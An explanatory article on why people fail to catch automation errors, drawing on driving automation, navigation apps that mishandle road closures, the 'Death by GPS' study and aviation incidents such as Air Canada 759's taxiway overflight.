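# Keeping human attention available when automation disagrees with the environment: evidence from aviation and automated driving

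## What does it mean for automation to disagree with the environment?

Navigation apps, aircraft autopilots and driver-assistance systems rely on information about the world, such as maps, satellite positions and radar echoes. Automation disagrees with the environment when its assumptions, display or actions do not match the situation outside. For example, a navigation app may display "continue straight" when a barrier blocks the road. In daylight and at low speed, the driver can easily see the barrier and stop. Disagreements are harder to handle when the evidence is fainter or there is less time, as when a pilot lines up with a runway under repair or a driver's car steers itself towards a stopped vehicle at night. Since the 1970s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked why people miss such disagreements, or notice them and do nothing.

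### Four routes to the same barrier

The app may be using outdated data. For example, if workers closed the road this morning and the closure is not yet in the database the app uses to compute routes, the app will give an instruction that was correct yesterday.

A navigation app can also have a current map but a false position. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of radio signals, and someone can spoof it by sending counterfeit signals that it accepts as real. The app then gives a sensible instruction for a road that the driver is not on.

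When a car steers and controls its own speed, automation may disagree with the environment because the sensors cannot reliably tell some objects apart. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an example. The Ford Mustang Mach-E's adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, but above 65 mph it does not slow for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this limit because a radar and camera can mistake a distant sign, overpass or bridge abutment for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system, but did not mention this limit.

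Finally, the disagreement can come from the driver's mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in. Suppose the driver left the app in cycling mode, and the barrier stops cars but lets bicycles through. Every component works as designed, but the driver has made a mode error, which means acting as if the automation were in one mode when it is in another. Mode errors in cars can be subtler. The Mach-E has a hands-free mode and a mode that requires hands on the wheel, each with its own icon on the instrument panel. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car automatically switches to the other mode. A driver who misses the change of icon will still have their hands off the wheel in a mode that requires them on it.

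These four problems need different fixes. A faster feed of road closures does not protect against spoofing, and a better map or radar does not help someone who has misread the automation's mode.

### Silent failures and announced ones

Some systems detect that they are near a limit and ask the person to take over, while others carry on. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) calls a failure silent when the vehicle gives the driver no explicit alert. It lists three causes: the system malfunctions, reaches a limit that its own checks do not cover, or misclassifies or overlooks something on the road. For instance, a car might lose track of one edge of its lane and start to follow some other marking. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) adds that silent failures can begin at any stage of automated driving, whether perception, decision-making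 or control.

Failures caused by stale data or false positions are almost inherently silent, because a system that could detect that its map was old could also display a warning. Whether a failure is silent also depends on where the person is looking. Mole and colleagues point out that a warning shown only as an icon amounts to a silent failure for a driver who is looking elsewhere.

A silent failure is harder to handle than an announced one because the person has to discover the problem without being asked to respond. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) used a silent failure in which a simulated car followed a path that led into the side of a motorcycle, no alert sounded, and only the driver's intervention could prevent the collision.

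### From cue to action

Six things have to happen before a person corrects a silent failure:

1. A cue exists. The barrier is in view, or an instrument shows a heading that does not match the road. Around a blind bend there may be nothing to see yet.
2. The person looks at it, and not at a phone, a passenger or the app.
3. The person notices it. Eyes can pass over a thing without its registering.
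4. The person understands that the automation is wrong. A driver may see the barrier and suppose that the route turns off just before it.
5. The person decides what to do: brake, steer, switch the system off, ask someone.
6. The person acts in time.

Each link can fail while the others hold, and the failures look the same from outside because the car keeps going in every case. A driver may be watching the road attentively, see the stopped vehicle, and still brake late or not at all because they expect the car to brake, as it always has before. This is an expectation mismatch, and a camera that tracks the driver's gaze would not detect it.

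The middle of the chain follows a standard account of situation awareness by the engineer Mica Endsley, who divided it into perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, conclude that to monitor adequately, drivers must understand how the situation will develop as well as attend to the road.

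A long chain is fragile because the chances of failure at each link add up. If each of six links holds on 95 of every 100 occasions on which the earlier ones held, the whole chain holds on about 74 of every 100 occasions (0.95⁶). Making one link perfect raises that only to 77. Real links are not equally strong. If people look at the cue only half the time, improving later links cannot make the whole chain hold more than half the time.

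Whether an action comes in time depends on the situation as much as on the person. Take-over time is the interval from a request or hazard to the driver's first effective steering or braking. For a car drifting out of its lane, Mole and colleagues relate the driver's reaction to the danger with a subtraction:

time left at take-over = time until the car would leave the lane, counted from the failure − reaction time

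A driver who reacts in 2 seconds has 2.7 seconds to spare if the car would have left its lane after 4.7 seconds, and none if it would have left after 2. So we can infer little about safety from a reaction time unless we also know how much time the driver had.

### Vigilance, complacency, bias and the loop

Several terms from the research literature name particular ways for the chain to fail, and writers do not always keep them apart.

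Vigilance is the ability to stay alert and sustain attention over time. The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals, or the slowing of their responses, as time on watch increases. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) separate this decrement from task disengagement, in which a person devotes less mental effort to the task. They treated total time on the task as the influence on vigilance and the time between required interventions as the influence on engagement. A rest break addresses the vigilance decrement, but someone fresh from a break may still disengage if no intervention is required for a minute and a half.

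Automation complacency means monitoring automation less often than some standard requires, and so missing failures or noticing them late. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition, but reports a working one in which a human monitors automation, does so at a less than optimal frequency, and performs visibly worse as a result. Unless someone has worked out the optimal frequency, meaning how often a sensible person would check, a missed failure shows only that the person was looking elsewhere at the time.

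Automation bias is relying on automation's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. It causes errors of omission, such as failing to spot a closed road because the app displayed no closure, and errors of commission, such as driving past a "road closed" sign because the route line continues beyond it. The second kind is stranger because the contrary evidence was available to the driver.

Being out of the loop is the broadest of these terms. Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan, initially disagreed about what "the loop" was, then settled on two criteria, physical control of the vehicle and monitoring of the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop. One who has handed over control but still monitors is on the loop. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. The group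 treats these states as regions of a continuum and distinguishes them from their consequences. Most other writers do not make that distinction, and use "out of the loop" to mean that a person no longer follows the situation well enough to step in promptly and correctly. The term has that meaning here too. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) attributes that condition to complacency and the vigilance decrement together.

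Merat's group also divides driving into three nested tasks: controlling steering and speed from moment to moment, carrying out manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds to minutes, and navigating over minutes to hours. A driver following an app turn by turn can be fully engaged in steering without knowing which way is north.

### What the levels of driving automation ask of people

The usual scale for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by what the person and the car are each supposed to do. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, even if the car sounds warnings or brakes in an emergency, because these interventions are only momentary. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial automation, it handles both, but the driver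 must watch the road and be ready to act at any moment. The Mach-E's hands-free mode is Level 2 because drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road.

At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions and the person no longer has to watch, but must take over when asked or when something obviously breaks down, such as a burst tyre. At Level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe state without human help within its set conditions, and at Level 5 it can do so wherever a person could drive.

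Silent failures are therefore the driver's responsibility mainly at Levels 1 and 2. The levels describe who designers intend to monitor the road, but people may not perform that role. SAE states that a driver who stops monitoring the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

When a hazard is present, a detector, whether human or machine, either responds (a hit) or does not (a miss). When there is no hazard, it either responds (a false alarm) or correctly does not respond. How often each outcome occurs depends heavily on the base rate, the share of occasions on which a hazard is present.

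Suppose a car's sensors detect 10,000 stationary objects ahead, of which 10 are stopped cars in its lane and the rest are things like signs and bridges. If the system brakes for 90% of the stopped cars and, wrongly, for 1% of everything else, it produces 9 hits, 1 miss and about 100 false alarms. Only about 8% of its brakings are justified. Engineers can require stronger evidence before the car brakes. If that cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the hit rate to 60%, the system produces about 10 false alarms and 6 hits, but misses 4 of the 10 stopped cars. For a given sensor, fewer false alarms mean more misses. Ford's rule for cruise control above 65 mph is at one extreme of this tradeoff, since it eliminates both false alarms and hits for stationary objects.

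The same arithmetic applies to a person who doubts a machine. Suppose an app gives 10,000 instructions and 10 are wrong, so its reliability (the share of occasions on which it does its task correctly) is 99.9%. If a driver senses something wrong with 9 of the 10 bad instructions and 1% of the good ones, the driver will have about 109 doubts, and the app will be right in about 100 of them. Following the app despite a vague doubt, such as a feeling that this is the wrong road, is therefore the right choice about eleven times out of twelve. These odds depend heavily on how clear the cue is. Seeing a barrier is much stronger evidence that the app is wrong, because drivers hardly ever see one that isn't there.

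### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the first clear general statement of the problem automation creates for human operators. It deals mainly with chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Operators are left with the tasks designers cannot automate, which come down to monitoring whether the automation works and taking over when it does not.

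Even motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour, according to Bainbridge, who cited vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators will not check equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

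Even an alert operator cannot reliably tell whether a computer's decisions are right. In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge argued that a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. The operator therefore cannot verify its decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was too weak to make the decisions, it is a poor standard for accepting them, so Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

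Taking over is no easier. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. Operators also lose track of the current state, or never learn it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. A takeover also usually means that something has gone wrong, so it requires more skill than ordinary operation.

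Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits two pairs of researchers who preceded Bainbridge. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry raised many of the same worries about cockpits in 1980, and Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automatic one. Bainbridge extended the argument to any system that keeps a person in reserve, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates it for software agents.

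The paper bases its argument on other people's experiments, and parts of it apply only loosely to driving. The half-hour limit concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas a driver sees many events through the windscreen, nearly all of which the automation handles correctly. Her design advice applies more directly. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled, so she wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She considered a human back-up feasible when a process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If failure takes seconds and gives no warning, she held that only a reliable automatic response will do, and that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. At Level 2 the driver is the back-up, and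 a car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres every second.

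## Why do navigation apps miss temporary road closures, and what do drivers do then?

A navigation app leaves steering and braking to the driver, so drivers usually have more time to recover from a wrong instruction than from a steering error by an automated system. The app computes routes from a stored network of road segments, without a view of the road ahead. Each segment has attributes such as its length, its speed limit and whether traffic may use it. When a road closes temporarily, a person or software has to change that last attribute, then change it back when the road reopens.

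### From the road crew to the screen

Waze, a navigation app that Google owns, lets approved partners such as city road departments submit closures by automatic data feed, online map editor or email. According to Google's instructions for these partners, a closure from the feed or the editor appears on the map within one to four minutes, while an emailed one may take up to two business days.

Some closures are delayed or lose detail before they reach drivers. If a submission lacks information, map editors review it before it appears. Waze accepts only closures of the full roadway, so a closed lane shows up as a traffic jam once cars have slowed down. Google's troubleshooting list for partners includes checking whether a closure appears in the editor but not on the public map, or on one phone but not another, which suggests that even a correct entry sometimes fails to reach drivers.

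Many agencies first record closures in their own mapping software. In July 2026 Esri, which makes the widely used ArcGIS software, began to let agencies send those records to Google Maps and Waze. Mitchell reports in *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze* that more than 100 communities contribute closures through Esri's programme. The link saves agencies from entering each closure twice, but someone still has to record it in the agency's own software.

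Drivers are another source. McNeal (2026), in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*, explains that when a driver reports a crash, an object on the road or construction work, the app normally shows the report to others nearby, asks them to confirm it, and lets it expire if nobody does.

Phone movement also provides evidence, because a cluster of slow phones usually means slow traffic, but it can be misleading. In February 2020, Google Maps displayed a traffic jam when a German artist had 99 phones report a location at once (deCourville, 2026, *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*).

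A complete absence of phones is harder to interpret. Suppose that phones pass along an open road independently of one another, at an average rate r. The chance that none passes for a time t, even though the road is open, is then:

P(no phones in time t) = e^(−rt)

An open street that averages one phone every two minutes has about a 0.7% chance of going ten minutes without one, so a gap that long is good evidence of a blockage. On a lane with one phone an hour, the chance is about 85%, and it falls to 1% only after more than four and a half hours, when many closures are already over. Even on the busier street, marking a road as closed after ten minutes without a phone is risky if software applies the rule widely. If it watched 10,000 such streets, all open, it would wrongly mark about 67 of them as closed in any given ten minutes.

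Navigation apps also need evidence to reopen a road. Google says Waze reopens one when the closure's end time passes, the agency reports that the work is finished, or an algorithm detects a significant amount of driving on the supposedly closed road. Because the app steers its users away from that road, the algorithm's evidence can come only from drivers who ignore the app's directions or have it open without using it for directions.

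In an invented example of how the minutes add up, a water main bursts under Mill Lane, and the city sends its closures to the app through a data feed.

| Time | What happens | Mill Lane | App shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The crew puts up a barrier | Closed | Open |
| 08:12 | The supervisor phones the control room | Closed | Open |
| 08:25 | A clerk finishes entering the closure, with an end time of 14:00 | Closed | Open |
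| 08:28 | The feed delivers the closure | Closed | Closed |
| 11:30 | The crew finishes early, removes the barrier and tells nobody | Open | Closed |
| 14:00 | The closure expires | Open | Open |

In the morning, the app shows Mill Lane as open for 28 minutes after it closes, and the feed accounts for only 3 of those minutes. The app later shows the road as closed for 150 minutes after it reopens. If the app would normally send two cars a minute along Mill Lane, it sends 56 to the barrier and later diverts 300 unnecessarily. If the city had reported the closure by email, the crew might have gone home before anyone entered it.

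### Open roads shown as closed

In September 2026, Google Maps showed Scotland's A9, which runs 273 miles from Perth to Thurso, as closed when it was open. The app recommended a single-lane road near the villages of Guay, Tulliemet and Ballinluig, and two-way traffic soon overwhelmed it. Some drivers had to reverse to get out, according to deCourville. Loupia (2026) reports in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* that the traffic paralysed three villages for a whole weekend and that residents could not leave their homes. Google said it had fixed the problem, but users were still reporting trouble days later.

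A false closure is harder for a driver to discover than a missing one. A driver whose app misses a closure reaches the barrier, but a driver whose app shows a false closure is routed away from the road and doesn't see that it is open. Drivers on the A9 could see other cars continuing north, but this was weak evidence that the road was open, since there might have been an obstruction ten miles further on. Taking the detour was reasonable for drivers who had no other information.

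The source of the false closure is unclear. Contractors were working on the same part of the A9 that year, and Traffic Scotland's *A9 Tay Crossing To Ballinluig* (2026) announced a temporary roundabout there from June, but no published evidence connects the works to the error. The Courier's *Frustration as Google Maps diverts A9 traffic through Perthshire villages* reported that during earlier roadworks between Perth and Luncarty, Google Maps also showed the A9 as closed when it was open, and sent drivers through villages such as Almondbank. Someone's record of a narrowed or rearranged road may have ended up in the app as a full closure. In June 2025, the app also wrongly showed several German motorways as closed during a busy holiday period.

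In October 2026, Google Maps failed to clear old alerts. McNeal found users complaining that crash reports and other alerts stayed on the map for hours or days. He saw many such reports around Indianapolis, Minneapolis and Iowa City, and Chicago was also affected. An old crash marker does less harm than a false closure because it may not change the route, but it gives drivers a reason to ignore the next marker, which may be real.

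Google could mark fewer open roads as closed by requiring more evidence of a closure. The app would then send more cars to real barriers while that evidence accumulated. Ford faced the same tradeoff between misses and false alarms with stationary objects.

### Real closures with bad detours

An app can also show a closure correctly but give drivers a wrong route around it. In February 2026 the District of Coldstream, British Columbia, had closed part of Aberdeen Road for sewer work. The local news site Vernon Matters reported in *Infrastructure work making progress in Coldstream* (2026) that the closure applied "to all but local traffic", so people could still drive to the homes along the road. On 27 February, the site's *Google Maps showing incorrect routes around Aberdeen Rd. closure* (2026) reported that Google Maps was directing drivers across private property and open fields to reach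 four residential streets and a park.

The District of Coldstream's *Aberdeen Road Closure Update* stated that the only legal way in was Aberdeen Road, entered from Highway 6. The exception for local traffic probably explains the error. If the app's data could only mark a road as "open" or "closed", the software would have ruled out the one correct route and looked for any other line on the map that reached the address. Google says that Waze leaves private and dirt roads out of its directions, and a similar rule might have prevented some of these detours. The district asked drivers to stay out of the fields "even if suggested by navigation apps" and sent crews to put up more signs.

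This kind of error is dangerous in snow, because when a highway patrol closes an interstate for a blizzard, the smaller roads nearby are usually in worse condition. The South Dakota Department of Transportation's *Why Navigation Apps Are Not Helpful During Winter Weather Events* explains that an app finds the next quickest route without accounting for why a road is closed. The department advises drivers not to use navigation apps in winter storms and to check the state's road reports instead.

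In January 2017, heavy snow closed Arizona's State Route 64 near the Grand Canyon, and at least four vehicles carrying tourists, two of them buses, got stuck on a forest road. Rescuers needed a snowplough to reach 45 people on one bus, whose driver said the GPS unit had recommended the road, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Don't let GPS, navigation apps replace common sense* (2017). Earlier that winter, a family from Pennsylvania had followed forest roads around another seasonal closure and become stranded. The mother walked 26 miles for help and suffered frostbite.

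### What the "Death by GPS" study counted

These cases show what can happen but not how often. The largest systematic study of such incidents is *Understanding "Death by GPS"* by Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017). They first asked police departments and US safety agencies for existing records and found that nobody kept any, so they used news reports, as public health researchers do to study rare events that no register covers.

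The team searched the LexisNexis news archive and found 408 relevant English-language articles published from 2010 onwards. Removing opinion columns and duplicate accounts left 158 articles, each about a different incident. Two researchers trained in geography and computer science classified each incident by its severity, its type, the technology's role and several other features. To test the categories, both first classified the same 40 articles. Their agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.95, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

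Fifty-two people died in these 158 incidents. Ninety of the incidents were crashes, and 51 of those involved a single vehicle, often one that hit a wall, a guardrail or a low bridge. In another 31 incidents, a vehicle got stuck or stranded. Twenty-five were long detours. In one of these, skiers heading for the Alpine resort of La Plagne ended up in the town of Plagne, 715 km away. Seven drivers went the wrong way along a road, and five incidents involved trespassing.

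The articles gave enough detail to classify the technological cause in about 120 cases:

| What was wrong with the guidance | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect facts about a road | 64 |
| Unclear or oversimplified instructions | 18 |
| Unsuitable or unexplained choice of route | 18 |
| Wrong destination with a similar name | 8 |
| Place name linked to the wrong coordinates | 7 |
| Missing or incorrect roads or other map objects | 5 |

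Physical features such as width and surface accounted for 30 of the 64 incidents in the first row, the height of bridges for 17, and temporary blockages for 3. These incidents come from news stories, which report failures that ended badly but not drivers who met a barrier and turned round. The sample therefore cannot show how often apps miss closures, what share of drivers notice, or how much missed closures matter.

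Lin and colleagues acknowledge other biases. Newspapers favour fatal accidents, which would inflate the share of deaths. But when a driver dies alone, there may be no witness to say what the app displayed, and such deaths never enter the sample. About 97% of the articles came from the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The incidents also predate almost a decade of changes to maps and routing software.

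People most often cite the finding that 78% of the incidents involved drivers from outside the area. However, the researchers could determine whether drivers were local in only 63% of incidents, or roughly 100. More importantly, people use navigation more when they are away from home, as the researchers acknowledge. If non-locals made half of all trips with navigation, their risk per trip would be about 3.5 times that of locals (78 ÷ 22). If they made 78% of those trips, the risk would be the same for both groups. Nobody has measured this share, so the study's data cannot show how much of the 78% reflects greater risk and how much reflects greater use.

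Individual cases show how unfamiliarity can matter. One woman who drove into a swamp said afterwards that the device had routed her down that road and that she had assumed it was safe because she did not know the area. Another driver was told at night to take the first left at a roundabout. The first legal left came just after a motorway exit ramp, but the driver turned into the ramp and died. A third turned right onto a railway line beside a slip road and drove along it for ten kilometres. The software may have made this error harder to notice. Many apps correct for small satellite errors by moving the displayed position to the nearest road, so the screen could have shown the car on the road.

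### The bridge at Snow Creek

Philip Paxson died on 30 September 2022 in Hickory, North Carolina, while driving home from a daughter's birthday party through an unfamiliar neighbourhood. His car fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek from a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. State troopers found no barriers or warning signs at the bridge, which had no public owner to put them up. Neither the state nor the local authorities maintained it, and the original developer's company had dissolved.

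Paxson's family sued Google and several property companies for negligence in September 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google sued after man drove off collapsed bridge while following map directions* (2023), their complaint alleges that Google Maps gave directions across the bridge and that several people had warned the company about it. One Hickory resident reported the bridge through the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020. Google replied by email that November that it had received the report and was reviewing it, but the family alleges that the company did nothing more. Google offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

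If the allegations are right, the information entered the system two years before the crash but did not get past review, so faster feeds would not have helped. The case also differs from most in the "Death by GPS" collection because Paxson had very little chance to catch the error. There was no barrier or sign, and he did not know the neighbourhood, so he may have had no clear cue until he reached the edge.

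### Do drivers keep following unreliable guidance?

Unlike accident reports, an experiment can show how trust changes as errors accumulate. The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) describes one by Barry Kantowitz and two colleagues, who also published it as a journal article in 1997. They recruited 48 people aged 18 to 35 who knew Seattle and had each make four simulated trips, two through Seattle and two through an invented "New City". The two road networks had the same layout, but the researchers rotated New City's map by 90 degrees and used film from other places, so participants had no local knowledge of it.

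Each trip had seven stretches of road. Before driving a stretch, participants had to ask the system whether traffic there was light or heavy. They then watched film of the real conditions. They started every trip with a $15 bonus, lost a little of it for each stretch that was slower than the best choice, and lost half of what remained whenever they ran into heavy traffic. The information was always correct on the first two trips. On the last two, half of the participants got correct information for five of the seven stretches (71%), and the others for three of the seven (43%).

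Participants kept using information that was 71% accurate. Their trust fell after each error and recovered when the next report was correct. When accuracy was 43%, trust recovered less, and participants rated their trust in the system below their confidence in themselves. They also asked more questions when the information was poor, about 35 per trip compared with 27.

Even with perfect information, participants lost more money in Seattle, the city they knew, than in New City ($10.34 against $8.67), although they asked for information about as often in both. They apparently relied more on their own idea of Seattle's traffic, which was less accurate than the system's reports. In one earlier experiment, people accepted advice less readily as they learned an artificial road network, but in another, familiarity with a real network made no difference.

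The unreliable trips always came last, which is a weakness in the design. Practice probably does not explain the results, because participants improved between the first trip and the second, and practice should have improved the later trips too. A bigger limitation is that the task differs from meeting a closed road. Participants discovered an error only after committing themselves to a stretch, so the experiment measured how they treated a source with a known record of mistakes, not whether they would notice that the road ahead contradicted it. The error rates were also very high by current standards. If people still rely on a system that is wrong about two stretches in seven, an app that is wrong once in a thousand instructions will give them almost no reason to check it.

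### What can a driver check against?

The best cross-check is a source whose errors are independent of the app's. A second navigation app may not be independent, because both apps may get their closures from the same feed. If a clerk at the road agency entered the wrong street, the agency's website can show the same mistake as the app. The website helps when the agency has the right information but the app has lost or delayed it. It may also give the reason for a closure, which matters in snow.

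Signs and barriers are more independent, and a barrier across the road should always override the screen. But they can also be out of date. At Queen's View, a viewpoint in Perthshire, contractors mistakenly left closure signs up after they stopped work on a Friday night. The Courier quotes their spokeswoman as saying that crews let through any traffic that reached the works, so drivers who obeyed the signs took an unnecessary detour.

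Drivers on an unfamiliar road cannot check the app's route against local knowledge. A resident of Hickory knew that the bridge was gone, and residents of Coldstream knew that no road crossed the fields. Visitors also don't know what is normal in the area, so they cannot easily tell whether a narrow, rough lane is the usual way to a village or a sign that the route is wrong. The Seattle results suggest that local knowledge also has a drawback, because drivers who know an area override correct advice too. However, knowing that a bridge has collapsed is more reliable than a feeling about which street is usually busy, and live data can often be more accurate than that feeling.

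Some checks need no local knowledge. Sergeant Aaron Dick, who coordinated search and rescue in the Arizona county where the buses got stuck, advised drivers to turn around as soon as a suggested road becomes rough or difficult. He also recommended checking that the device ranks routes by shortest time, because the shortest-distance setting connects roads regardless of their condition. Drivers can change that setting before leaving, when they have no traffic to watch and no time pressure.

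## Why do flight crews miss closed runways?

Airports announce closed runways more formally than road crews announce closed roads. Airport staff issue a NOTAM, an official notice to pilots of a temporary change, and airline dispatchers include it in the briefing package that the crew reads before departure. Busy airports also include closures in their ATIS, a broadcast of the weather and the runways in use. In five events between 2017 and 2024, this information reached the cockpit, but the crews still did not have the closure in mind.

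### Air Canada 759

San Francisco's airport has two parallel runways, called 28L (left) and 28R (right) for pilots landing towards the west. Taxiway C runs alongside them, to the right of 28R. On an ordinary night, a pilot cleared to land on 28R sees two lit runways and lands on the right-hand one. On 7 July 2017, 28L closed for construction at 11 p.m. and its lights went off about 12 minutes later. The two lit strips were then 28R on the left and the taxiway on the right.

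Air Canada flight 759, an Airbus A320 from Toronto with 140 people on board, arrived just before midnight. The NTSB's *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018) describes how its crew lost track of a runway closure. The notice was on page 8 of a 27-page package, partly in bold and with a red "NEW" label. The first officer gave the notices a "quick scan" and could not recall it. The captain remembered seeing it, and later said that the two had discussed it but gave it little weight because they expected to land before the runway closed. But the schedule had them landing at 11:03, three minutes after the closure, and they already knew they would leave late. Before descending, they also printed the ATIS, which mentioned the closure on lines 8 and 9 of 14, all in capitals. Neither pilot remembered reading that part.

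An instrument landing system (ILS) could have exposed the error that followed. It sends a radio beam along the runway's centreline, and a cockpit display shows whether the aircraft is left or right of it. The crew were flying a visual approach and had to tune the ILS by hand as a backup. No other approach in Air Canada's A320 database required this, and the instruction was in the middle of a paragraph on the chart's second page. The first officer missed it, and the captain did not notice the omission when checking the settings.

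At 1,100 feet, 3.6 nautical miles from the seawall at the airport's edge, the captain turned to line up with runway 28R but lined up with taxiway C, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The first officer was looking down, entering settings for a possible aborted landing and searching the charts for the runway's heading. The captain saw lights across what appeared to be the runway and asked the first officer to check with the tower. The radio frequency was busy, so the first officer could not ask until the aircraft was at 300 feet. The controller scanned 28R again and replied, "There's no one on runway two eight right but you." The runway was empty, but the aircraft was heading for the taxiway, and no one had asked whether it was lined up correctly.

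Seconds later the captain of the first waiting aircraft radioed, "Where is that guy going?" Flight 759 passed over that aircraft at 100 feet. At 89 feet its crew applied power to climb, four seconds before the controller told them to. Flight 759 sank to about 60 feet over the second airliner, clearing it by 10 to 20 feet, before climbing. The crew landed safely on 28R on their next attempt. Neither pilot recalled seeing any aircraft on the taxiway.

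### Expectation bias

The NTSB uses the term "expectation bias" to mean that people perceive a scene in line with what they expect, so a mistaken belief can survive contrary evidence. It includes confirmation bias, the tendency to look harder for evidence that supports a belief than for evidence against it. The Air Canada captain misperceived the scene itself, unlike a driver in an expectation mismatch, who sees the hazard correctly.

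Some of what the pilots saw suggested a runway, and some of it suggested a taxiway. The wingtip lights of two of the waiting aircraft were about 200 feet apart, the width of the runway, and their flashing red beacons resembled approach lighting. But the taxiway had green centreline lights, whereas a runway's are white, and flashing yellow guard lights on its surface. The pilots later remembered the green lights but had continued anyway. The taxiway also lacked several kinds of lights that a runway has, but people find it hard to notice things that are missing.

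The expectation was reasonable, because the captain had never seen 28L dark and the first officer had landed at San Francisco two nights earlier, shortly before 28L closed for that night. How much the bias contributed is harder to establish. The captain had been awake for more than 19 hours and the first officer for more than 12, and it was nearly 3 a.m. by their body clocks. The NTSB concluded that fatigue probably made the bias harder to overcome. Later flights also erased the cockpit voice recording before Air Canada's senior managers learned how close the aircraft had come to a collision, so the account of what the pilots were thinking depends on their memories.

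Nine other aircraft flew the same approach after 28L closed that night and landed on 28R without incident. The pilots of the last one, a Delta flight about four minutes ahead, knew that 28L was closed but still wondered whether they were lined up with the correct strip. They resolved the doubt by checking the sideways guidance from their navigation computer, and then saw "28R" painted on the surface at about 300 feet. Knowing about the closure had not removed the illusion, so they also needed a way to check their position that did not depend on how the lights looked.

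### Four take-offs

At 5:43 a.m. on Tuesday, 25 June 2024, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 took off from runway 29 at Portland, Maine, two minutes before the runway was due to reopen. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* on the flight, which does not yet assign a cause, lists 32 notices for Portland in the crew's briefing. The crew read the notice of the runway's weekend closure, and the captain assumed that it would also list any other days. The weekday closure was in a separate notice, which was underneath another application on the tablet. AeroInside's *Southwest B737 at Portland on Jun 25th 2024* (2024) reproduces the weekday notice, which has the words "RWY 11/29 CLSD EXC XNG AND TAX", followed by the five weekdays, out of order and starting with Thursday, and then the hours, 0230 to 0945.

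"11/29" is one runway with a name for each direction, and the abbreviations after "CLSD" mean that aircraft may still cross it or taxi on it. The times are in Coordinated Universal Time, so a pilot in Portland had to subtract four hours to learn that the runway reopened at 5:45 local time.

Other information reinforced the crew's mistake. An airline application listed runway 29 as the one to expect, and the crew received take-off data for it, which crews do not normally get for a closed runway. They saw a truck leave the runway, but no lighted X or other closure marking. The tower was closed until 5:45. According to AVweb's *Officials Investigating Southwest Flight That Departed From Closed Runway*, controllers tried to warn the crew, who were using a different frequency.

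In three Australian cases, the runway was open but shorter than usual. Airline crews often take off at less than full thrust to reduce engine wear. They calculate the thrust they need from the aircraft's weight and the available runway length. If the length they use is too long, the aircraft may still be on the ground when the open part of the runway ends.

On 30 November 2022, a Virgin Australia 737 took off from runway 19L at Brisbane without its crew realising that works had closed the last 871 metres. The headline of the notice about the works named only 01R, which is the same runway used in the other direction. The captain had also misread a dispatcher's note to mean that the works did not affect 19L, and dismissed the notice. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Runway excursion involving Boeing 737-8FE, VH-YFH* (2024) found that the captain copied the correct take-off run available,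 "2689 TORA", in metres, from the airport's information broadcast (ATIS) onto the take-off card, but then calculated the thrust for the normal length. The first officer did not see that entry and made the same mistake, so their results agreed. At about 100 knots, the first officer saw a line of cones across the runway, judged that the aircraft would clear them, and continued the take-off. The aircraft cleared the cones by 50 to 70 feet.

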